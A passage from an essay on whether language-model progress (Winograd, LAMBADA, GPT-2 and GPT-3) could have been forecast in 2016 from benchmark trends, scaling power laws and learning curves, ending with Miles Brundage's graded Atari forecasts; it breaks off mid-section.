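The competition's winners may have been right that some reasoning was necessary, but they didn't expect a system to acquire it mostly by learning to predict text. Aristo passed 80 percent using pretrained models and text search, with no explicit program for reasoning about science, but Clark and colleagues found signs of reasoning in those models. Without training on such questions, Aristo correctly answered 94 percent of a set of questions containing "not", such as which of four people is not tall. It got only 6 percent right when it had to count the objects someone was holding.

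### Why scores near chance cannot be extrapolated

On a hypothetical test of 273 two-choice questions, the best system in mid-2016 got 144 right, or 52.7 percent, about the same as Liu's score on the Winograd schemas. The best system two years earlier got slightly fewer right. From these scores, a forecaster must predict when a system will reach 90 percent.

A straight line through the raw scores gives one answer. A more realistic choice is an S-shaped curve that starts at the guessing level of 50 percent. To fit it, we first convert the share of correct answers p into the share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score,

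r = 2p − 1,

and then draw a straight line through the log-odds of r. In 2016, for example, r is 2 × 0.527 − 1, or about 0.055. A score of 90 percent corresponds to r = 0.8.

| Correct answers in mid-2014 | Straight line reaches 90 percent | S-shaped curve reaches 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 137 | 2045 | 2019 |
| 139 | 2057 | 2023 |
| 141 | 2084 | 2032 |
| 143 | 2219 | 2072 |

A program that guesses gets 136.5 questions right on average, and its score typically varies by about eight. All four scores for 2014, and the 144 for 2016, are therefore consistent with guessing. Yet a difference of six correct answers in 2014 changes the date predicted by the S-shaped curve by 53 years. If the 2014 score had been 145, both methods would predict that no system would ever reach 90 percent.

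The top row of the table gives 2019, the year RoBERTa reached 90.1 percent on the Winograd schemas, but a forecaster could have obtained that date only by luck. A third score would add little, because luck would affect it just as much.

A much larger test would reduce the effect of luck, but a forecaster still couldn't tell from flat scores when they would start to rise. Finer measures can help. On LAMBADA, a forecaster could have tracked the probability models assigned to the right word, which can rise for years before that word becomes a model's first choice.

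### Flat scores as evidence of slow progress

In 2016 many researchers concluded from these low scores that success was far away. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that common sense was a "very very difficult problem", and he did not expect anyone to pass the next contest, planned for February 2018. Schoenick and colleagues took the science exam results as a sign that AI could not yet get beyond the surface of a text. Clark and colleagues note that a Japanese project to pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam reportedly ended in 2016, partly because it was hard to build a machine that could grasp meaning broadly.

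This view has some merit. If hundreds of teams try a problem and the best methods all stop at about the same score, those methods probably have little left to give. Repeated failure should also lower our estimate of how soon someone will succeed. One simple way to work out by how much is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. After n years without success, the chance of at least one success in the next k years is

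k / (n + k + 1).

At the end of 2016, the Winograd challenge had gone about five years without a solution. The formula puts the chance of a solution in the next three years at 3 / (5 + 3 + 1), or one in three. This estimate is rough, because the chance of success was probably not the same every year and few teams had tried. It was reasonable to think that success by the end of 2019 was unlikely, but five years of failure were not enough to rule it out.

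Ortiz's own forecast was sound. The organizers never held another contest, but no published system was close to 90 percent in February 2018. RoBERTa passed that mark on the standard schemas 21 months later.

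## Scores plotted against data and model size

All the forecasts so far use plots of scores against the date. Scores rise because researchers train on more data, build larger models or find better methods, and a plot against time combines the three effects. A forecaster in 2016 could have separated them with a learning curve or a similar plot against model size. A learning curve shows how a system's score changes as its training data grows. Researchers had already published both types of plot, and some of the learning curves for language were 15 years old.

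### From a million words to a billion

Michele Banko and Eric Brill, researchers at Microsoft, wanted to improve a grammar checker. Before designing a new method, they tried training existing ones on more text. The task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Nobody had to label the examples, because well-edited text already contains the right word, and a program can hide it and try to restore it. Predicting the next word doesn't require labeled examples either.

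For *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. This was about a thousand times more text than anyone had used to train programs to choose between confusable words. They trained four simple learning methods on a million words, then on five million, and so on up to the full billion, and tested them on a separate million words from the Wall Street Journal. Averaged over ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of the number of training words, so each tenfold increase in text added about the same number of points.

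A forecaster with less text would have reached the opposite conclusion. In *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill first plotted the curve for a single method up to one million words, the usual amount at the time. The curve seemed to flatten, and they remark that this might lead someone to expect only minor gains from more text. In the full experiment, the worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million. One simple method, which only counted the neighboring words, was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. A small fixed benchmark such as Penn Treebank could therefore favor a method that does worse than others when trained on more text.

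They also examined the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that never appeared in the training text, so more text might have fixed the mistake. In 42 percent, the nearby words were not enough to determine the answer. More text would not have helped with these without a better method, and the learning curve did not show this limit.

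### How a power law works

Later researchers usually described such curves with a power law:

L = A × D^(−α)

L is the loss, which for a language model is the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity). D is the amount of training text, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how steeply the loss falls. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.

To cut the loss by a tenth, we need to multiply the text by some number k for which k^(−α) = 0.9, which gives

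k = 0.9^(−1/α).

With an exponent of 0.1, k is 0.9^(−10), or about 2.9, so a model trained on one billion words would need 2.9 billion to cut its loss by 10%. If its perplexity had been 30, it would fall to about 21.

| Exponent | Text needed to cut the loss by a tenth | Text needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2 times as much | about a million times as much |
| 0.1 | 2.9 times as much | 1,024 times as much |
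| 0.2 | 1.7 times as much | 32 times as much |

A small error in the exponent therefore changes the forecast greatly, and exponents can differ even within one experiment. In Banko and Brill's experiment, the error rate for choosing between "then" and "than" fell from 3.76 percent with a million words to 1.22 percent with a billion, an exponent of log(3.76 / 1.22) / log(1,000), or 0.16. For "among" and "between", the error rate fell from 18.17 to 9.79 percent, an exponent of 0.09. Halving the error again would take about 70 times more text for the first pair and about 2,300 times more for the second.

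The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. If accuracy on "then" and "than" kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, it would reach 100 percent at about 28 billion words. A power law through the same two points gives an error of 0.7 percent at that size.

The unknown floor also matters for language models. Suppose the loss is 5 bits per word, of which 2 are unavoidable. To cut the total by a tenth, the avoidable part must fall from 3 bits to 2.5. At an exponent of 0.1, this takes (3 / 2.5)^10, or about 6.2 times as much text, compared with 2.9 times if the floor were zero.

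### Translation with a trillion words

In a 2005 talk, Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a bar chart of translation quality against the number of training words. The scores rose steadily up to a system trained on well over a trillion words with more than a thousand processor cores. Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023), one of whom attended the talk, describe it in *First Tragedy, then Parse*.

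Google used the extra text to train an n-gram language model, which predicts each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. The model helped the system choose fluent translations. It needed text in only one language, so Google could train it on far more text than the translated documents provided.

Thorsten Brants and colleagues published the details in 2007. *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* (Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini, 2012) summarizes their finding that translation quality improved linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, from billions to trillions of words. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of BLEU points.

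Turchi and colleagues then measured how much scores rose with each doubling of translated training documents, which are harder to obtain. They trained systems on random subsets of two collections, with up to 18.3 million French-English sentence pairs and 5 million Chinese-English pairs. When the test documents came from the same collection as the training text, each doubling added about 1.5 points for French and 2.1 for Chinese. On news articles from other sources, each doubling added about 0.6 points for both languages.

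The lines were almost straight in every case, but their slopes give very different forecasts. At 2.1 points per doubling of the text, a gain of ten points would take about 27 times as much text, compared with about 100,000 times as much at 0.6 points. To choose between the slopes, a forecaster would have had to know how closely future training text would resemble the test.

### Larger networks on the One Billion Word benchmark

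The best evidence on neural language models came out in February 2016, ten months before the cutoff. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) trained LSTMs of different sizes on a collection of news sentences containing roughly 0.8 billion words. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013) had introduced this collection as a compromise between the abundance of web text and the amount any researcher could handle. The table gives each model's size as the number of units in the layer that carries information from word to word.

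| Network | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 512 units | 54.1 |
| 1,024 units | 48.2 |
| 2,048 units | 43.7 |
| 8,192 units, without dropout | 37.9 |
| 8,192 units, with dropout | 32.2 |
| Two layers of 8,192 units, with dropout | 30.6 |

Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network relies less on memorized details. A further change to how the largest network processed input words lowered its perplexity to 30.0, compared with the previous single-model record of 51.3.

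The three smallest networks are enough for a simple forecast. Perplexity fell from 54.1 to 43.7 when the number of units grew fourfold, so another fourfold increase should give

43.7 × (43.7 / 54.1) = 35.3.

The actual results at 8,192 units were 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it. The forecast is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding units, because the larger networks also passed more information from each step to the next.

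A forecaster who plotted perplexity against the number of parameters, as later researchers did, would have found no useful trend. The three smallest networks had between 0.82 and 0.83 billion parameters, because nearly all of their parameters encoded the vocabulary of 793,471 words. The previous record holder had 20 billion parameters and did worse than a network with 0.82 billion. Someone had to work out which kind of size mattered before a forecaster could find a trend and extend it.

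Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that "size matters" and that their best models were the largest that fit in the memory of a graphics chip. They also argued that better hardware and the amount of text on the web had made large-scale language modeling much easier. They were right that larger models would score better, but they gave no curve for predicting the next model's score.

Ciprian Chelba of Google was less confident. He remarks in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (2017), a set of slides from four months after the cutoff, that increasing data and model size "becomes unproductive after a while". When the training data grew from 10 billion to 100 billion words of search queries, the perplexity of the best n-gram model fell from 114.5 to 87.9, while that of a neural network fell only from 111.1 to 101.0. A forecaster could have taken this as evidence that neural networks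 gain little from more text.

However, the n-gram model had grown from 4.1 billion to 24.5 billion parameters, while the neural network had stayed at 4.1 billion. The network was probably too small to use the extra text. When model size is fixed, a curve of scores against data can flatten even if a larger model would keep improving.

### The power laws published after the cutoff

Much of what was missing came only in December 2017, when Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They measured how error changed with the amount of training data in translation, language modeling, image processing and speech recognition, and found that it followed a power law in all four. Better models lowered the error but did not seem to change the exponent, so on a logarithmic plot the line moved down without becoming steeper.

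If that holds generally, a forecaster can measure the exponent with current methods and use it to predict the progress of later ones. The exponent still has to be found by experiment, since Hestness and colleagues say no theory explained the values they found.

They were not quite the first to find such laws. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) cites a power law between error and training data from as early as 2015. It objects that the earlier studies, including the one by Hestness and colleagues, gave no way to predict how well a particular model would do. Such a prediction requires a formula that includes both model size and the amount of data.

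In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published power laws for Transformer language models. One of their charts shows the loss falling as the amount of training text grows, for models of several sizes. Saphra and colleagues reproduce this chart and compare it with Och's from 15 years earlier. Both show steady gains from multiplying the amount of text, but Och's chart plots translation quality, while Kaplan's plots how well the models predict text.

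Even then, many researchers did not expect much from larger models. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), an essay by a supporter of scaling, recalls that GPT-3 was at first a disappointment because a large increase in size had brought only moderate gains on benchmarks. Within half a year, according to the essay, researchers were saying that anyone could have predicted the results by extrapolation. This is one partisan's recollection, but it is a good reason to doubt that the 2016 curves were as obvious at the time as they look now.

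### Exponents, chips and money

Jozefowicz and colleagues trained their LSTMs on 0.8 billion words, while Google had trained n-gram models on more than a trillion by 2005. A forecaster looking at the curves available in 2016 could therefore have known that enough text existed to train a neural network on about 1,250 times more data.

Suppose the loss followed a power law with no floor, starting from a perplexity of 30, and the network grew as needed. A trillion words would then reduce perplexity to 5.3 with an exponent of 0.1, or to 10.8 with an exponent of 0.05. Both are below 12, the perplexity that Shen and colleagues later took as the level of human writing on this benchmark, though 10.8 is only slightly below. With either exponent, a forecaster could have predicted that neural networks would write convincing sentences once they could learn from that much text.

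But the exponents here are only illustrations. The forecast extends over a 1,250-fold increase in text, and the published results on this benchmark varied the size of the network, not the amount of text. Banko and Brill's curves did cover a thousandfold range, but for simple programs choosing between two or three words. A forecaster could not have measured the exponent properly from published tables. That would have required an expensive experiment, training many neural networks on different amounts of text.

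The date depends on how quickly researchers could obtain enough computation. Jozefowicz and colleagues needed three weeks on 32 GPUs to get their best results. Training the same network on 1,250 times as much text would take about 1,250 times as much computation, or 10.3 doublings.

| Time for computation to double | Date of a 1,250-fold increase, starting in February 2016 |
|---|---|
| Two years | late 2036 |
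| One year | mid-2026 |
| Six months | early 2021 |

The first row corresponds to Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power doubling about every two years. Saphra and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used to train leading AI models had been doubling in less than a year, and in some estimates much less. Chips improved more slowly than that, so developers must also have used more of them or run them for longer. A 2016 forecast based only on the price of chips would have given a date more than a decade too late. The dates in the table are too early for any given rate of growth, because a larger network needs more computation for every word.

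Software can also change how much computing power and memory a model needs. According to Saphra and colleagues, large commercial systems led the yearly translation contests until 2013, when an academic group using modest hardware clearly won for translation into English. The group's main advantage was KenLM, a program that let large n-gram models run with far fewer computing resources.

### How much came from better methods

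With a power law, we can also express the gain from a better method as a multiple of the amount of text. A method that cuts the loss by a tenth at every amount of text has the same effect as using 2.9 times as much text if the exponent is 0.1, or 8.2 times as much if it is 0.05. The multiple is larger when loss falls more slowly with data, so a forecast that leaves out better methods can be far too pessimistic.

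On Penn Treebank, where all models train on the same text, better methods explain nearly all the progress between 2014 and 2018. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* also gives the size of each network. One with 20 million parameters had a perplexity of 82.7 in 2014, and one with 23 million reached 52.4 in 2018, a fall of 37 percent. In 2014, more than tripling the size to 66 million parameters lowered perplexity by only 5 percent, because a larger network trained on just a million words mostly memorizes them.

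Better methods had also improved the older n-gram models. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman combined the known improvements to a simple model that predicts each word from the previous two. Together they cut perplexity by 38 to 50 percent, depending on the amount of training text.

Size mattered more on the One Billion Word benchmark. Enlarging the network from 512 to 8,192 units lowered perplexity from 54.1 to 37.9, and dropout lowered it further to 32.2. On a log scale, the larger network accounts for about 69 percent of the improvement and dropout for the rest. Size's share may be even greater, because Jozefowicz and colleagues used light dropout on their smaller networks.

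Methods accounted for nearly all of the progress on one benchmark and perhaps a third of the gain on the other, so a forecaster could not have relied on a single percentage. The value of a method can also depend on the amount of data. *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (Khayrallah and Koehn, 2018) shows BLEU scores for English-Spanish systems trained on between 0.4 million and 385.7 million words. With the least text, a neural system scored 1.6 and an older phrase-based system, which translates by looking up short sequences of words, scored 16.4. The neural system overtook the older one at about 15 million words, and with the most text it led by 31.1 to 28.6. A forecaster who had tested neural translation only on the smallest collection would have rejected it.

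## From separate test scores to one general system

All the curves so far measured one task at a time. To predict GPT-3, a forecaster at the end of 2016 also had to expect that a single system would do many tasks without separate training for each. No curve led to that conclusion, but an argument with four steps could have:

1. Models will keep getting better at predicting text.
2. A model that predicts text better will also do better at other language tasks.
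3. It will do those tasks without training on labeled examples of them.
4. This will work for many tasks, so one system will cover many benchmarks.

The forecaster needed all four steps to hold. Suppose, for illustration, that they gave the first a 90 percent chance and the others 70, 50 and 80 percent, each assuming the earlier steps held. The chance of the conclusion is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or about 25 percent. Someone could therefore find every step reasonable and still expect the conclusion to be false.

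### Why no series measured generality

Eckersley and Nasser proposed a measure of generality. Their notebook includes the problem of building systems that solve a wide range of diverse problems and gives it a single metric, "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". The notebook lists no measurements for this metric.

Even if results had existed, the metric would have made a poor time series. A system either passes or fails, so partial progress doesn't show, and the target changes whenever researchers solve another problem. Passing also requires an odd mixture of skills, including playing Breakout, labeling photographs and transcribing speech. Of the 62 metrics marked as solved, 46 were Atari games, and only two (the bAbI puzzles and the Hutter Prize text) tested written language. GPT-3 would have failed because it reads and writes only text.

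The rules of the other tests were written for systems trained separately for each task. According to Eckersley and Nasser, a metric should ideally describe what software can learn to do from a given type of training data. SQuAD, for example, came with more than 87,000 training questions. Researchers trained a network on them, reported its score, and trained a new network for the next test. They did not have to report results for the SQuAD network on translation, a task it could not do.

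### The evidence for each step in 2016

The first step had good support because perplexity and bits per character had both been falling for years, although nobody knew how far they could fall.

The best evidence for the second step came from word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, which a program learns from the words that occur near it in large amounts of unlabeled text. "Hospital" and "clinic" occur near similar words, so they get similar lists, and a system trained on labeled examples containing one of them can handle the other better. In their GPT paper, Radford and colleagues call the wide use of word vectors the most compelling evidence until then that unlabeled text helps with other tasks. However, the vectors mainly carried over knowledge about single words, so a network trained on labeled examples still had to learn how to combine them.

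Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, went further and pretrained a whole network. They trained one LSTM to predict the next word and another to read a text and then reproduce it. They then trained each network further on labeled examples. The table shows error rates (%) on three tests: judging whether long film reviews are positive (IMDB), judging single sentences from film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes), and sorting emails by topic (20 Newsgroups).

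| Starting point | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 13.5 | 20.3 | 18.0 |
| Word vectors | 10.0 | 20.5 | none listed |
| Predicting the next word | 7.64 | 21.7 | 15.3 |
| Reproducing the text | 7.24 | 20.3 | 15.6 |

Pretraining clearly helped on two of the three tests, but next-word prediction was the better method on only one, and it made the results worse on Rotten Tomatoes. The paper's text also gives a higher IMDB error for next-word prediction, 8.98 percent. Dai and Le suspected that this method trained the network to look only a few words ahead. Their strongest result in favor of unlabeled text came from the other method, in which the network was trained to reproduce text. When it was first trained this way on millions of Amazon film reviews, its error on Rotten Tomatoes fell from 20.3 to 16.7 percent.

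A forecaster could have concluded that unlabeled text was valuable, but not that predicting the text was the best way to use it. Dai and Le also did not compare better and worse text predictors, so a forecaster could not use their results to estimate how much a given fall in perplexity would help on another task.

Few researchers followed them at first. In November 2016, *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* found that pretraining by next-word prediction significantly improved networks that turn one text into another. According to a later revision, researchers had still not widely used unlabeled data in this way, and recent speech recognizers had not needed pretraining. Someone extrapolating from the field's habits could have expected pretraining to become less common.

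There was very little evidence for the third step. Dai and Le's networks needed labeled examples of every task. A 2015 chatbot by Vinyals and Le came closest to being an exception, because it could answer some factual questions from what it had learned in training. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the GPT-2 paper, says that Vinyals and Le described this ability only in words because no good test for it existed. A forecaster could have read the chatbot's answers but had no score to plot.

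The evidence for the fourth step concerned methods, not systems. Dai and Le matched or beat the best published results on four datasets. They noted that those earlier results had come from several different methods, and suggested that theirs could serve as a general model for similar tasks. But they used it to make four separate networks, each for one task.

### How the signs became a trend

The first striking result came less than four months after the cutoff. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews, which took about a month on four graphics chips. They found that one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative. They had not designed the network to do this, but a review's sentiment helps to predict its words.

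That single unit classified 92.3 percent of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.9 percent for all the units together and a record of 94.1 percent. The researchers still needed some labeled examples to find the unit and choose a threshold, but far fewer than usual. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, a dozen labeled examples were enough to match some earlier systems trained on thousands.

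But the ability was narrow. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network's accuracy rose by only a little over one point when labeled examples increased 10,000-fold, and it ended slightly below that of a simple program that counts short word sequences. Radford and colleagues called this a "capacity ceiling" and noted that a network trained on product reviews learns little about hospitality or atmosphere. On a test with sentences describing pictures, the network did worse than older methods. The experiment supported the second step for tasks that resemble the training text but provided little evidence about the fourth.

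GPT extended the idea to 12 datasets in June 2018. After further training for each, it set records on nine of them. Radford and colleagues also tested altered versions of the model on eight tests. Without pretraining, the average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. With pretraining but an LSTM in place of the Transformer, it fell to 69.1. Pretraining, which researchers already had in 2015, therefore made more difference here than the Transformer did.

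The same paper contains an early curve for the third step. The researchers tested GPT on four tasks, without further training on them, by turning each task into a question about what text comes next. To judge a film review, for example, they added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative". Scores rose steadily as pretraining went on.

In the same month, McCann, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *The Natural Language Decathlon*, tried another way to build a general system. They wrote ten tasks as questions in ordinary English, such as "What is the translation from English to German?", and trained one network on labeled examples of all ten. The joint network scored higher on three tasks and lower on seven than separate networks of the same design trained on one task each. It scored 13.7 on translation, compared with 25.5 for the separate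 network, but 34.7 compared with 15.6 on extracting facts about relations not seen in training. Its ten scores added up to 571.7, compared with 586.1 for the separate networks.

This system could do many tasks, but it still depended on labeled examples. The GPT-2 paper argues that training a general system this way might take hundreds or thousands of different tasks, whereas the largest attempts had used 10 and 17. A forecaster who counted tasks per system in 2018 would have expected slow progress, because someone had to build a dataset for each new task.

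GPT-2 avoided this problem by relying on tasks that people already demonstrate in ordinary writing. A web page may quote a French sentence and then translate it, so a model that can translate will predict that page better. Radford and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. To get a summary, they ended an article with "TL;DR:", a label people use online before a short version. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reported rudimentary reading, translation, question answering and summarization, "all without task-specific training", though the scores were mostly low.

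| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in a conversation about a text (CoQA), F1 | 55 | 89 for people |
| English to French, BLEU | 5 | 41.0 for the Transformer trained to translate, 2017 |
| French to English, BLEU | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Summaries of news articles, average overlap score | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
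| Factual questions, percent correct | 4.1 | 30 to 50 for systems that search documents |

For translation and factual questions, the researchers put a few examples in the prompt, so these results are few-shot by the later definition. They wrote that GPT-2's performance without further training was "still far from use-able" in practice.

None of the scores in the table was a record, so no benchmark series would include them. Someone watching the translation records would have seen no change in February 2019, although GPT-2 had just begun to translate without being trained to. GPT-2 did set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests, but those tests were the closest to its training.

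In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported that GPT-3 raised the CoQA score from 55 to 81.5 with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and to 85.0 with several (few-shot). Their few-shot prompts usually contained between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3 percent right zero-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot, which beat every earlier model that had been trained on such questions and answered from memory. Brown, Mann and colleagues also tested seven smaller versions of GPT-3. On average over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster.

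Brown and colleagues warn against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark. GPT-3 still did badly on some reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and some test questions may have appeared in its training text. Even so, the third and fourth steps now had a measured trend. Researchers had tested GPT on four tasks without further training, GPT-2 on about seven kinds of task, and GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. These counts are not a benchmark series because they partly reflect what researchers chose to test. The average, however, used the same 42 tests for every model size.

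### Does perplexity predict abilities?

In 2021, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated at length questions such as whether a forecaster could have used the perplexity curve to predict when these abilities would arrive. Christiano expects progress to be mostly smooth because, before anyone builds a system that does something valuable very well, somebody usually builds one that does it slightly worse. Forecasters therefore have a trend to extend. Yudkowsky replied that we cannot tell from a smooth perplexity curve which abilities a model will have at any point on it.

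Yudkowsky's objection matters because a model can gain a useful ability with almost no change in its perplexity. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 20 on a text of a million tokens, 100 of which are answers to sums. If it then learns arithmetic and the probability it gives each answer rises from 1 to 90 percent, this saves log₂(90), or about 6.5 bits, per answer and about 650 bits in total. Spread over a million tokens, that is 0.00065 bits per token, which lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.99.

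*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* suggests that this also affects the order in which models learn. Knowing facts helps with prediction constantly, while reasoning correctly helps only occasionally, so a model will memorize a huge number of facts before it gains much from learning to reason. If this is right, we can't work out which abilities come with a given perplexity without knowing what is in the training text and how hard each skill is to learn.

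Christiano's view is better supported when we plot scores on the tasks themselves. The GPT-2 paper lists the scores of four models, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on LAMBADA and the Children's Book Test. We can fit a line to the log-odds of the three smaller models' scores against the logarithm of their size, then use it to predict the largest model's score.

| Test | Third-largest to second-largest model (percent) | Forecast for the largest | Actual |
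|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 55.5 to 60.1 | 65.6 | 63.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | 87.1 to 88.0 | 89.7 | 89.1 |
| Children's Book Test, common nouns | 92.4 to 93.5 | 95.1 | 93.3 |

All three forecasts are within 2.4 points of the actual scores, and two are closer than a guess of no change. This is an easy test, since the largest model is only twice the size of the next largest. Forecasting this way also requires scores on the same tasks from several models of the same design, which a forecaster in 2016 did not have.

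Lukas Finnveden did a larger version of this exercise with GPT-3's results in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He rescaled each score so that guessing counts as 0 and his estimate of the best possible result counts as 1, then plotted the scores against how well each model predicted text. Scores on most kinds of task improved at similar rates and in fairly straight lines. He noted that this was partly because researchers choose benchmarks of suitable difficulty for current models. The main exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models.

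His results support both sides. Performance on text prediction was a good guide to performance on the typical task, as Christiano would expect. But someone who applied the typical trend to arithmetic would have been wrong, and could not have known beforehand which tasks would be exceptions.

Finnveden later added newer models to his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, starting with Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Checking the forecast this way is difficult because the graph's horizontal axis is the loss on the text used to check GPT-3, and losses that other developers report on other texts are not comparable. Placing a new model on the axis requires estimating its loss from its size and training data, and an error in that estimate looks just like an error in the forecast.

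Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* ran hindcasts instead. It fitted S-shaped curves to the weaker models' scores only, then compared the curves' predictions with the stronger models' actual scores. The amount of computation used in training predicted overall scores fairly well on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks.

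Averages like these are easier to predict than single tasks because errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 42 tasks each miss by about 20 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast for the average misses by 20/√42, or about 3 points. A forecast can therefore be accurate for the average but far off for most of the individual tasks.

### Sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described the exceptions as a general pattern. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a test of short arithmetic problems, for example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

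Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right (percent) | Chance of getting all five right (percent) |
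|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 70 | 17 |
| 90 | 59 |

The first column rises in equal steps, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's progress looked gradual. A forecaster who had measured the first column could have anticipated the ability. Perplexity on LAMBADA similarly showed differences between models that all scored about zero.

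This is a convincing explanation of many sudden jumps, but it only partly answers Yudkowsky. People who use a model for arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so for them the jump in the second column is a real improvement. To predict it, a forecaster would also have had to think of testing language models on arithmetic. None of the 134 metrics in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook does this.

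Finer measures also work less well for multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20 percent and the most likely wrong option 10 percent. A larger model gives them 30 and 40 percent. The right answer has become more probable, but the larger model chooses the wrong one. To predict accuracy, we would have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong options too.

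### Forecasting task scores in 2025 and 2026

To predict task scores, researchers now often forecast a quantity that changes smoothly, such as the probability a model gives to the right answer, and then work out the score from that. This method suits multiple-choice tests, where every option has a probability. What to measure is less clear for a programming task, because many different programs can be correct.

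This method needs an existing test and results from models that can attempt it. The same is true of the capability score used by Pimpale and colleagues and the guessing floor in *Hinted Scaling Laws*.

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) bases its case against extrapolation on this limit. Erdil accepts that trends are often the more reliable guide for tasks AI can already do at some basic level, but not for tasks it can't do at all. For those, he would estimate the task's difficulty from the computation and experience a human brain needs to learn it. His main example is a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. It contains none of the abilities that stood out in 2025: question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics.

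The Eckersley and Nasser notebook of 2017 has metrics for all five abilities, including SQuAD for reading, a test of writing code for the rules of trading cards, and one of finding mathematical proofs. Erdil therefore goes too far in concluding that anyone extrapolating naively would have overlooked these abilities. Researchers were tracking them, but as separate problems, each with its own training data. The only metric that required one system to combine such abilities was the one without a result.

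## What forecasters of 2016 and 2017 predicted

The hindcasts show what someone would have predicted by extending the trends. A few people did publish forecasts at the time, which show which trends seemed worth extending. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, was among the most careful forecasters. He attached probabilities to his predictions and graded them afterwards.

### Extending the Atari trend

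Brundage's main series came from the Atari 2600 games that fill much of Eckersley and Nasser's notebook. Researchers rescale a system's points in each game so that random play counts as 0 and a professional game tester at DeepMind counts as 100:

score = 100 × (system − random) / (tester − random)

They then take the median or mean over about 50 games. The median is usually more informative, because a few games allow enormous scores. If a system scores 50, 80, 120, 200 and 5,000 on five games, its mean is 1,090 but its median is 120.

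In April 2016 Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the best results to date. In May he forecast a median of 190 to 250 percent by the end of the year, roughly the range between the line and the curve. The following January he found that two new DeepMind papers had reported results near the bottom and top of that range. A year later, however, in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) put the best median of 2016 at about 150 percent, or about 250 percent if systems tuned for each game are included. His forecast was therefore about right only if those systems count.

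In January 2017 he extended the trends by another year.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability he gave | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median between 300 and 500 percent | 80 percent | 434 percent |
| Median between 400 and 500 percent | 60 percent | 434 percent |
| Mean between 1,500 and 4,000 percent | 60 percent | above 1,500 percent |

The 434 percent came from Ape-X, a system in which many copies of a program play at once and send their most useful experiences to a central learner. It used far more computation and playing time than earlier systems. The best median Brundage could find with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223 percent, from a system called Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher he consulted, thought the forecasts would have failed if only results with equal computation counted. Brundage still marked them as correct because he had set no such condition.

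### Trends against enthusiasm

Brundage graded his forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened:

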